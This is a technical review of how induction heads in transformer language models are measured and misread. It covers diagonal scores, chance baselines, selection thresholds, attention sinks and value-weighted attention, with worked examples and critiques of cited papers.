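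A researcher can also build the first control into the test, as *Mechanistic Data Attribution* does by varying the block length between 8 and 20 tokens. If all 13 lengths are equally likely, a head that always attends a fixed distance back can match at most one of them, so its average score is at most about 0.08. Averaging over several lengths is also safer than comparing just two, since a head with ghost diagonals might match both by chance.

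Some heads may combine the two kinds of attention. If a head scores 0.8 on repeated tokens and 0.3 on unrepeated ones, the repetition accounts for roughly 0.5. The estimate is rough because the weights in a row must sum to 1, so a strong match can reduce the attention to the fixed distance. Passing both controls shows that a head's attention depends on the repetition, but not how the head detects it, because a head can pass by using either copied positions or information written by a previous-token head.

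### What counts as chance

A head that attends evenly to every available position gives each one a weight of 1/(*q* + 1) at reading position *q*, counting from 0. Its induction score is the average of these weights over the second copy:

$$S_{\text{even}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=N}^{2N-1}\frac{1}{q+1} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{N}$$

The even level is 0.0007 for *N* = 1,000 and 0.014 for *N* = 50. A score of 0.1 is about seven times the even level with blocks of 50 tokens, but below the even level with blocks of four.

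Attention sinks add little to the score. A sink's vertical line crosses the diagonal only once, so it can raise the average by at most 1/*N*, or 0.02 with blocks of 50 tokens. A sink at the first position adds nothing to an average over the second copy. Cheng and colleagues, who average over whole diagonals, leave out the first four positions because early tokens get disproportionately large weights.

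However, sinks make evenly spread attention a poor baseline for many heads. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first position and spreads the rest evenly, its chance level at *N* = 50 is about 0.0014 rather than 0.014. A score of 0.014 would then be ten times that head's chance level but still far too small to move much information. Whether such a head should count depends on whether the researcher is looking for any sign of matching or for heads that could affect the output.

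### Fixed thresholds, percentages and elbows

A fixed threshold is the easiest rule to state and repeat, but the right value depends on the input. When Cheng and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.1 to 0.001 to find the long-distance diagonals, nearly every head passed at distances below 10. Words in ordinary text attend a lot to nearby words, so they had to restrict the search to distances of 500 or more. Random tokens remove much of this local structure, but the even level still changes with *N*, so a threshold is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the block length.

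Another rule keeps a fixed share of the heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, ranks heads by how varied their outputs are over the course of training and suggests keeping about the top 18%, which would be 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. This kind of rule selects the same number of heads whatever their scores, so applying it to induction scores would label 26 heads as "induction heads" even in an untrained model.

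The evidence for the 18% figure is also weaker than it looks. Xu counted heads with a recognisable pattern in three models and found 28 of 144, 27 of 144 and 65 of 384, or 17% to 19%. But these counts cover only the 30 highest-ranked heads in each 144-head model and the 80 highest-ranked in the 384-head model, which is 20.8% of the heads in each. The share could not exceed 20.8%, and it was bound to be close to that limit because most of the highly ranked heads had a recognisable pattern.

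Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, combine thresholds with an elbow rule. They compute induction scores on 50 random tokens written twice and sort the heads from highest to lowest. On a plot of score against rank, they draw a straight line from the first point to the last. The elbow is the rank at which the curve lies furthest from this line, and they look for it only among the top 20% of ranks. The number of heads they keep is

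$$K = \max\big(\min(K_{\text{elbow}},\, K_{0.1}),\; K_{0.3}\big)$$

where $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and above 0.3. Suppose 30 heads score above 0.1 and 12 above 0.3. An elbow at rank 24 gives 24 heads, an elbow at rank 8 gives 12, and an elbow at rank 40 gives 30. The rule therefore keeps every head above 0.3 and no head below 0.1, and the elbow only decides about those in between. Unlike a percentage rule, it can return zero.

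The rule is lenient, selecting 24 to 26 heads, or about one in six, in versions of GPT-2 Small that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on different datasets. After the programmer who first got the offset wrong corrected his test, only five heads in the original GPT-2 Small scored above 0.55. Unless fine-tuning changed the scores a lot, most of the heads the rule selects must be weaker than those five.

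The count can also vary widely between versions of one model. For Llama-2-7B, it is 15 after fine-tuning on one question-answering dataset and between 49 and 61 after fine-tuning on the other five. The low count may mean that fine-tuning weakened many heads, or that the elbow jumped to a different bend in the curve. Readers can't tell which from the count alone, so a paper that uses an elbow should also show the sorted scores.

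### Selectivity ratios and their baseline

Xu tries to make scores comparable by dividing them by a baseline. The test input has 256 random tokens, with a pair A B somewhere in the middle and a second A at the end. For a head with weight *p* on B at the final position, the paper gives the selectivity as

$$\text{sel} = \frac{p}{1/(T-k)}$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *k* the number of target positions, here 1. The design excludes fixed-distance heads as well, provided that the gap between the two As varies from one sequence to the next. Xu assigns a head to a class, such as induction or previous-token, if its selectivity for that class is at least 30. Membership of the induction circuit requires 50, and membership of the previous-token circuit requires 100.

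The published formula can't have produced the published numbers. An attention weight is at most 1, so with *T* = 256 and *k* = 1 the ratio is at most 255. But Xu reports 681 for an induction head, 27,776 for a previous-token head in a GPT-2-style model, and almost 10⁸ for one in Pythia 1B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI.

Two details in the paper suggest that the baseline was the measured attention to other positions. A table for a small model lists a measured baseline of between 0.003 and 0.004 for each head, and the accompanying text defines selectivity as the ratio to that baseline. The paper also says that some runs needed 32-bit numbers because baseline values were too small for the 16-bit format. That format can represent numbers down to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a constant baseline of 1/255, or about 0.004, would not have been too small.

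If the baseline is the average weight on the other 255 positions, the ratio becomes 255*p*/(1 − *p*), which has no upper limit:

| Weight on the target | Published formula | Measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 26 | 28 |
| 0.16 | 41 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 128 | 255 |
| 0.90 | 230 | 2,295 |
| 0.99 | 252 | 25,245 |
| 0.999 | 255 | 254,745 |

The two versions hardly differ near the cut-offs. A selectivity of 50 corresponds to a weight of 0.20 with the published formula and 0.16 with the measured baseline. The versions differ greatly for heads that put nearly all their attention on the target. Ratios of 25,000 and 250,000 correspond to weights of 0.99 and 0.999, so the head with the higher ratio isn't ten times better at finding the previous token. The highest ratios depend mostly on how the software rounds tiny numbers.

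Whether the baseline includes the attention sink matters more. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first position, 0.005 on the target and 0.045 spread evenly over the remaining 254 positions. Its selectivity is about 1.3, close to chance, if the sink counts as one of the other positions, but 28, almost at the cut-off for class membership, if it doesn't. The paper's description doesn't specify which baseline was used, so anyone reusing the cut-offs should check Xu's released code.

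The cut-offs also depend on the length of the input. With blocks of 50 tokens, a perfect induction head scores only 73 times the even level. A cut-off of 50 times that level would therefore require an induction score of 0.69, compared with a weight of 0.20 in the 256-token test.

### Noise floors and threshold sweeps

Xu estimated how high selectivity gets by chance by replacing the correct target with a random position 500 times for each model, and used the 99th percentile of the results as a noise floor. Induction selectivity was above this floor for 18.1% of heads in Pythia 160M and 18.5% in Pythia 410M, which Xu sees as independent support for the 18% rule. But in three models with about a billion active parameters, the share was 25.8% (Pythia 1B), 4.7% (OLMo 1B) and 27.3% (OLMoE), so the rule doesn't hold for them.

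A floor at the 99th percentile still lets some heads through by chance. At a rate of one in a hundred, a model with 384 heads would have about four false positives. The floor also doesn't rule out fixed-distance heads. A head that always attends at the tested distance will score higher there than at any random target, so the two controls are still necessary.

Xu recommends a selectivity cut-off of 2 as a first filter and 50 for claims about the circuit. The low cut-off is meant to lose as few real heads as possible, which makes sense when a later experiment will remove the false ones. But the figures reported for it are inconsistent. Xu reports that 2 is above the noise floor in every model and that 21% to 38% of heads pass this cut-off. Every head that passes must therefore be above the floor, but in OLMo only 4.7% of heads are. The 4.7% and the 21% to 38% may come from different inputs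 or count different classes of head.

The cut-off of 50 came from Pythia 410M, where removing all heads above it brought accuracy on the induction test to zero. Xu then checked it in the three larger models by removing all heads above a series of cut-offs from 100 down to 2. The results are easier to judge as numbers of correct answers out of the 2,000 test sequences:

- Pythia 1B gets 81 right when intact. Without its three heads above 50 it gets 5 right, without the six above 30 it gets 1, and without the eleven above 10 it gets none.
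- OLMo 1B gets only 20 right when intact. Removing two heads, both above 100, leaves 1 correct answer.
- OLMoE gets 96 right when intact and none without its four heads above 50. A cut-off of 30 selects the same four heads.

A cut-off of 50 catches most of the effect in all three models. The sweep can't support much finer distinctions, because the choice between 30 and 10 in Pythia 1B depends on a single test sequence, and the whole effect in OLMo is 19 sequences. A cut-off chosen by ablation also needs a matched-random control, since removing any heads from a layer may do some damage.

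The best cut-off differs between models, and for more complex tasks the heads differ too. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu applied the procedure to four such tasks, including identifying the indirect object of a sentence, in three models of about this size. The procedure worked in all three models but identified a different circuit in each.

### When most heads are sink heads

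A researcher might sort all the heads in a model by labelling each with its highest-scoring pattern. Xu tried this with six classes: induction, previous token, duplicate token, first token, current token and nearby tokens. It worked fairly well in a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, where about 20% of heads were in the first-token class. But in larger models most heads are sink heads by the end of training, with 54% in Pythia 1B and 78% in OLMo 1B.

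With that many sinks, the highest-scoring pattern is often the least informative. An induction head that finds only a weak match leaves much of its attention on the first position, where it usually picks up little content. One head in Pythia 410M has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, so its label is "first token", but removing this head alone halves the model's accuracy on the induction test.

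Labelling each head by its best class finds one induction head among the 80 top-ranked heads of Pythia 410M. When Xu instead checked all 384 heads for an induction selectivity of at least 50, whatever their other patterns, 11 passed. Eight of these were outside the top 30 in the general ranking, so a search limited to the top 30 would have missed them.

The labels also depend on which position one measures. Xu classified heads at the last position of the input and then at four earlier ones, and about a fifth of the previous-token and current-token labels changed. A diagonal score avoids much of this noise because it averages over *N* reading positions.

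The problem affects induction heads more than previous-token heads. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined ten training checkpoints from each of the three larger models and found no sink heads in the first two layers. Many previous-token heads are in these early layers, while the induction heads Xu identified in the same models are all in later layers, among the sinks. It is therefore better to rank every head by its induction score alone, as the heatmaps in Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* do, than to sort heads into classes first.

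## Heads that the diagonal test misses

A head with a low induction score may still do induction, because the test covers only one form of it. A head scores high only if, in meaningless text, it matches identical tokens at one known distance and attends to the token right after the match. Researchers still rely on this test. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026), for example, uses it with blocks of 50 tokens.

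Some papers also use low scores to rule out induction, as *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* does for its "opinion heads". The paper counts a head as an induction head if it scores above the 95th percentile on both the diagonal score and the copying score, and only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads do. Both scores are measured on random tokens, so low scores rule out only the copying of exact tokens. Opinion heads could still find the named answer through an inexact match.

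The random text may be a smaller problem than the exact matching. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on speech and text. For each token in ordinary text-to-speech prompts, they measured the attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. The scores were distributed across heads similarly to those from repeated random tokens. But both methods require exact matches, so a head that matches loosely could score low on both.

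The ranking of heads also depended on the kind of token. Of the 50 heads that scored highest on speech tokens in these prompts, 25 were not among the top 50 for text tokens. Setting the output of those 25 heads to zero harmed the model about as much as zeroing all 50.

### Loose matches

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying attention heads and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers computed an induction score on ordinary text by averaging the attention between positions where literal induction applies. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched tokens that were related but not identical. The researchers call the latter "fuzzy" induction and note that their score doesn't track it, because the score compares only the tokens themselves.

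One of these heads responds to rhyme. In a poem, it attended most strongly from the word "gleam", which had not occurred before, to the line break after "dream". To find out why, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which are recognisable properties represented in the model's internal vectors. In the main pair, the query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's QK circuit matched more loosely than a literal induction head's, but its OV circuit copied the line break in the same way.

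The same head also did standard induction, attending from the end of "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". A head that matches loosely also matches exact repetitions, so it might get a moderate score on random tokens. But it could score close to zero if it depends on rhymes or line endings, which rarely occur in random tokens.

Detecting a loose head requires natural text with marked targets. For example, Luger and colleagues found heads that match words across languages. To test for such a head, a researcher could use an English passage followed by its French translation. For each French word, the researcher marks the token after the English counterpart and averages the attention to these positions. Word order differs between the languages, so the targets don't form a diagonal. Pairing the French text with an unrelated English passage gives a baseline. A paraphrase in the same language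 also works if the score excludes words that occur in both versions.

A test with marked targets can find only the relations that the researcher thought of testing. Other heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 matched antonyms, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. HeadVis lets researchers browse the texts on which a head attends most strongly, which can reveal relations that nobody would have put into a test. Browsing takes more work and doesn't give a score for comparing all the heads in a model.

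### Heads that copy whole words

Some heads match the context exactly but copy a whole word instead of the next token. Tokenizers often split a word into pieces, so that "waxwing" becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head copies the next piece. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, reasoned that a head carrying the whole word should also make the second piece more likely. They tested each head as follows:

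1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, the same random tokens again and the piece "w".
2. Make a corrupted version by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, which leaves nothing to copy.
3. Take the head's output at the last random token before the final "w" in the original, and insert it at the same position in the corrupted version.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

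A head's concept copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other entities. For the token copying score, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one. In the four models they tested, the two scores were either unrelated or negatively correlated. To check whether heads copy any list of tokens, they also measured the effect on the second token when the tokens were random. The largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect with real words.

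The concept copying scores are very small. The top head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second piece by 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head. These scores alone would be weak evidence for a separate way of copying, so the ablations matter more.

For these, the researchers gave the model a list of ten words followed by a second list, in which the words were translated, replaced by synonyms or antonyms, or copied. They replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages on unrelated text. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

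| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | accuracy drops | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | copying fails |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it has two ways to copy them. Without its top 32 token heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy, changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line meant to do the same thing.

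Another experiment tested whether concept heads carry meaning independently of language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of these heads while Llama-2-7b translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted those outputs while the model translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

Token heads and concept heads are less clearly separated in other models. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also harmed translation, and in OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on much less data.

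Concept heads tend to score low on the diagonal test because they attend to the last token of the next word. If "windowpane" is split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window" and a concept head to "ane". In a block of *N* tokens written twice, the last token of a word with *m* tokens lies at offset −(*N* − *m*), which for "windowpane" is two places to the right of the induction diagonal. The targets for words of different lengths therefore lie on different diagonals, and random tokens contain no multi-token words.

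Feucht and colleagues therefore inserted a known word of two to five tokens after the first random block and measured the attention to the word's last token. In Llama-2-7b, this score correlated at 0.44 with concept copying, compared with 0.63 between the usual prefix-matching score and token copying. Both scores are useful for shortlisting heads, but the correlations are too weak for them to replace the intervention. Some concept heads scored up to 0.20 on the usual test, so a low cut-off would catch a few of them.

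A translation list can also separate token heads from concept heads. After the last "10." in a French-English list, a token head should attend to the first token of the tenth French word, and a concept head to its last token. The word must have at least two tokens, because otherwise both heads would attend to the same one. In the ablations, the difference between concept and token heads was also weaker for words with only one token.

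### Several earlier occurrences

When a block appears twice, each token in the second copy has only one earlier occurrence to match. In text, a token usually has several, and induction heads divide their attention among them in different ways. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and inspected heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 mostly to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 attended to all of them and to the tokens around each match.

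This matters as soon as a researcher uses more than two copies and reads only one diagonal. Suppose the input is A B C D written four times, with positions numbered from 0. The last A is at position 12 and has three earlier occurrences, so the valid targets are the Bs at positions 1, 5 and 9:

```
position     0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10  11  12
token        A   B   C   D   A   B   C   D   A   B   C   D   A
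latest       .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   1   .   .   .
even         .  1/3  .   .   .  1/3  .   .   .  1/3  .   .   .
first        .   1   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

The targets lie at offsets −11, −7 and −3. The usual formula counts only the attention at offset −3 and gives the following scores at position 12. The last row is for a head that spreads its attention over all 13 positions without matching anything.

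| Head | Weight at −3 only | Sum over all three targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to the latest match | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Divides attention evenly among matches | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Attends to the first match | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Attends evenly to all positions | 0.08 | 0.23 |

All three induction heads put all their attention on valid targets, but the one that divides it evenly gets a third of the score of the one that attends to the latest match, and the one that attends to the first match gets nothing. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject both. The correction is to add up the weights on all valid targets in each row before averaging over rows:

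$$S_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\;\sum_{j \in T(q)} A_{qj}, \qquad T(q) = \{\, j < q : x_{j-1} = x_q \,\}$$

Here $x_q$ is the token at position *q*, *T*(*q*) is the set of targets (the positions just after earlier occurrences of $x_q$), and *Q* is the set of reading positions with at least one target.

The formula doesn't need a fixed block length, so it also works on natural text or on random tokens that recur at varied gaps. Testing several gaps can catch heads that match only nearby or only distant tokens, which a test at a single distance of 49 might miss. But the cut-off has to account for the number of targets. For 50 tokens written four times, a head that attends evenly to everything scores 0.006 on the latest diagonal in the fourth copy, but 0.017 on the sum of all three diagonals.

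A head like head 7 would still lose part of its score, because some of its attention falls next to the targets. Marking the neighbouring positions too would include that attention in the score, but it would also raise the scores of duplicate-token heads, because each target's left neighbour is the earlier occurrence of the current token.

### Choosing an occurrence by its context

A sum over all targets counts attention to every earlier occurrence equally, although often only one predicts what comes next. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition of their phrase, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to that repetition. They then made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each one three times in random order. Head 7 at first attended to matches in all the versions, but later it attended almost only to matches in the same version.

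Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each arrangement eight times, shuffling the arrangements. A token can have different successors in different arrangements, so a head has to use the preceding tokens to find the right one. In three Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers, which the researchers call adaptive heads, learned to do this as the sequence went on. Static heads, mostly in earlier layers, attended to successors from any arrangement.

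They had selected the induction heads with the standard test, so the adaptive heads in this group had passed it, but the test could not distinguish them from static heads. Some heads outside the group also learned to attend to the right successors, and the standard test alone would have missed them.

When Saanum and colleagues ablated a previous-token head in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost lost its ability to choose the successors from the right arrangement. The mechanism may be chains of previous-token heads that carry information forward from several positions back, which would let the induction head compare longer stretches of text.

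Another test used 16 natural sentences, each with its examples in both orders. One sentence mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returns to the Alamo and ends in "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio", while a static head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". Summing the attention on both continuations would give the two heads similar scores. A researcher can tell them apart by dividing the attention on the correct continuation by that sum.

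A simpler input for the same purpose is [A][X][B] … [C][X][D] … [A][X], where both B and D have followed X but only B has followed A X. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* reports that a two-layer model without MLPs assigned a probability of 0.065 to B and 0.013 to D. B's advantage shrank as the sequences got longer and disappeared at six tokens. The post attributes the advantage to a first-layer head that gathers information from the last four or five tokens. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found that a small model trained on artificial languages had a head that attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens.

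A head can attend to full and partial matches at the same time. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer induction circuit can weight every earlier position by an exponential function of how much its context matches the current one. Suppose each matching token multiplies the weight by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If one position matches on two tokens and 20 others match on one, the best match gets only 0.27 of the attention shared among them. Sequences of repeated random tokens rarely contain such partial matches, so a head's score on these sequences can be much higher than its attention to the best match in prose.

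Data from a larger model partly fit this account. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on extracts from four novels. The token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token received only 1.7% of the attention that did not go to sinks. To compare matches of different lengths, Oskin divided the attention on each position by the head's average attention at the same distance. This ratio was 1.7 for a match of one token, 3.8 for two and 4.6 for three or more. Longer matches get more attention, but the increase slows, so the account holds only if tokens further back count for less than recent ones.

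On natural text, dividing a head's attention to matches by its average attention at the same distance corrects for its general tendency to attend nearby. This can also reveal heads whose total attention to matches is small. Oskin identified 13 heads whose attended positions were consistently useful for predicting the model's next token. Some attended mainly to the earlier occurrence of the current token rather than to the token after it, so the duplicate-token diagonal is more likely to find them than the induction diagonal.

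Match length doesn't explain all of these heads' choices. Oskin compared a slightly larger group of 16 heads with a rule that always picks the occurrence with the longest matching context. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads made a prediction, they were right and the rule was wrong. In roughly four-fifths of these, the occurrence they chose shared no preceding token with the current text, and it often came from the same scene of the novel. This suggests that the heads use meaning, but the comparison selects cases with little overlap, and Oskin did not measure how common such occurrences are among all the candidates. A test on natural text would need that baseline and targets labeled by the scene or person they refer to.

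## What a head moves from the positions it attends to

The induction score measures where a head attends, but what the head adds to the residual stream also depends on the vectors at those positions. Moving the matrix $W_O$ inside the sum in the formula for the head's output gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, f_j, \qquad f_j = W_O v_j$$

Each position therefore contributes its attention weight times a transformed value $f_j$. Suppose that on repeated random tokens a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first position, where the transformed value has length 0.1, and 0.1 on the induction target, where it has length 4. The first position contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the target one of length 0.4. The head's induction score is only 0.1, but the target accounts for about four-fifths of the sum of the two lengths.

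### Weighting attention by the length of the values

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this correction, which measures the length of $A_{ij} f_j$ instead of the weight alone. They ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia extracts and found that, in an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths of $f_j$ was 22% of their mean. The correction is therefore modest for many tokens.

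In BERT, high weights on the separator token usually went with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69). These weights produce many of the vertical lines in BERT's attention patterns, so much of the attention in those lines moves very little. The correlation was weaker for the start token (−0.34), commas and full stops (−0.25), and all other tokens (−0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. BERT seems to discount common words through their values, an effect that doesn't show in the attention pattern.

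In a translation model, the researchers matched each English word to the German word with the highest attention weight, then to the one with the longest weighted vector, and compared both results with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using vector lengths. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of measure, since the error rates averaged over all layers were 68.5% for weights and 60.4% for lengths.

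Later work extends the method to other models and uses. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) derives similar decompositions for left-to-right models. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) measures a head's contribution by the average length of its output vector before multiplication by $W_O$, so it would overrate a head whose $W_O$ shrinks that vector.

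Lengths alone ignore direction, and two long vectors can cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add a third factor, the cosine of the angle between the transformed value and the output:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f_j\rVert}{\lVert h_i\rVert}\,\cos(h_i, f_j)$$

These contributions add up to 1 in each row, like attention weights, but they can be negative. For the head in the example, they depend on the angle between the two vectors:

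| Directions of the two vectors | Length of the output | Contribution of the first position | Contribution of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| At right angles | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Opposite | 0.31 | −0.29 | 1.29 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured each token's contribution to the output of a whole attention layer. The attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in the contributions for positions after the first, but only 8% for the first position. For the later positions, multiplying the weight by the length of the value raised the figure to 58%, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83%, so direction mattered more than length.

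These percentages can't show that the contribution is a good measure of importance, because it is defined as the product of the three factors. To test this, the researchers ranked tokens by each measure and zeroed the values of the highest or lowest ones, leaving out the attention sinks. In all four models they tested, contribution weights best identified which tokens the model could do without, and raw attention weights were the worst at it.

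### Attention sinks

Because softmax weights add up to 1, an induction head that finds no match still has to attend somewhere. The blog post *Attention sink* selects heads in GPT-2 that score at least 0.4 on repeated random tokens and then runs the model on 128 tokens of ordinary text. On that text, the selected heads put most of their attention on the first token. (The formula printed in the post describes the duplicate-token diagonal, but the code averages the induction diagonal.)

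Sinks can take up much of a model's attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues, who found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

A head can do this without writing much if the value at the sink is small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality, by which a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together:

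$$\lVert h_i\rVert \le \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\lVert f_j\rVert$$

For the head in the example, the limit is 0.49, whereas with full attention to the target the head would write a vector of length 4. Attending to the sink nearly switches the head off, so training may favor small sink values. A start token works well as a sink because the causal mask allows the first position to attend only to itself. Its vector is therefore the same in every text, and each head can learn a fixed response to it.

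Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks also actively cancel part of what a head moves from other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transformed values of later tokens tend to point in a shared direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them, so many small attention weights can add up to an unwanted contribution in that direction. The value at the first position has a cosine of about −0.2 with the others, so it partly cancels this contribution.

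Shrinking the first token's value in layers 2 to 30 made the model's predictions steadily worse, so the model evidently depends on this vector. But a trained model may come to rely on any vector that is always present, so this doesn't prove that cancelling is the vector's purpose.

They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink's weight is well below 1, and attribute this to the opposing directions. But their formula can put the minimum below 1 even without opposition. If the sink's value vector has length 1 and the average of the other attended values has length 4, a cosine of −0.2 between them makes the output shortest at a sink weight of 0.90. If the two vectors are at right angles, the output is shortest at 0.94. A minimum below 1 is therefore weak evidence of opposition, and the measured angles are better evidence.

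Deleting the sink has a different effect from shrinking its value. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that a model processing a long stream of text collapsed when Xiao and colleagues removed the first few tokens from its memory. Without the sink, the remaining weights must add up to 1, so in the example the weight on the target would rise from 0.1 to 1, and a nearly inactive head would write ten times as much.

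Other researchers have argued that sinks limit how much information mixes from layer to layer, or that they hold global information that affects the output (both views are cited in *BOS Summary*, 2026). If "global information" means information about the current text, a fixed start token in a left-to-right model can't hold it, because that position attends only to itself.

The softmax may not be the only cause, either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) computes a matrix of how strongly each position affects later ones in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without softmax attention. The first token's share grows with depth and exceeds nearly all others in the last layers, which can't be explained by weights having to add up to 1.

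### Different weights, same output

Because a head's output is a weighted sum, two different attention patterns can produce the same output. Suppose the values at three positions are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is normally possible in a real head when the text is long enough. With *n* positions and value vectors of $d_v$ entries, keeping the output and the total weight unchanged imposes at most $d_v + 1$ conditions on the *n* weights. When *n* exceeds $d_v + 1$, the weights can therefore change in at least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions, as long as none becomes negative. In GPT-2 Small, where $d_v$ is 64, the argument applies from the 66th position onwards.

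In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argue that the proof has a gap. A head can't produce every possible pattern, because its scores come from products of short query and key vectors, so it may be unable to produce some of the alternative patterns. They conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had claimed, though still not always unique.

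This ambiguity affects bright diagonals the least. If a head puts all its attention on one position, another pattern can give the same output only if some weighted average of the other values equals the value at that position. In the example with three numbers, no other pattern gives the same output as full attention to the 3, although other patterns can match full attention to the 2. The induction score is also unambiguous, because researchers compute it directly from the attention weights and don't have to infer them from the output.

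Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the pattern that has no effect on the output. They subtract from each row of weights the component that the values map to zero. In BERT, this removed the peak in attention to the separator token in the middle layers, which agrees with the later finding about short vectors.

Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that effective attention corrects less than weighting by vector length does. It removes only weights that cancel completely, so it could leave a weight of 0.9 on a very short vector. It also usually changes nothing for texts no longer than $d_v$ tokens.

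### A position is not its token

Even a large weight on a long vector doesn't mean that the head is moving information about the token at that position. In the induction circuit, the vector at B's position also contains the information that the preceding token was A. A later head that attends there could move information about B, A or something else, depending on its OV circuit.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. For each vector inside the model, they computed how strongly it responded to small changes in each input token, as a share of its total response to all tokens. The token at the vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share in about 30% of cases.

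After the last layer, a trained linear map could still identify 93% of the original tokens from their vectors. The map only had to choose among the tokens in the same input, 58 on average, so its accuracy doesn't show that each vector still consisted mainly of its original token.

A later measurement appears to show much less mixing. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) also takes into account the vector that each layer passes on unchanged and the rescaling that follows. It compares the length of the total contribution from other positions with the length of the position's own contribution. In BERT, other positions accounted for only 18.8% on average per layer, whereas an estimate from the attention weights alone would have been 97.1%.

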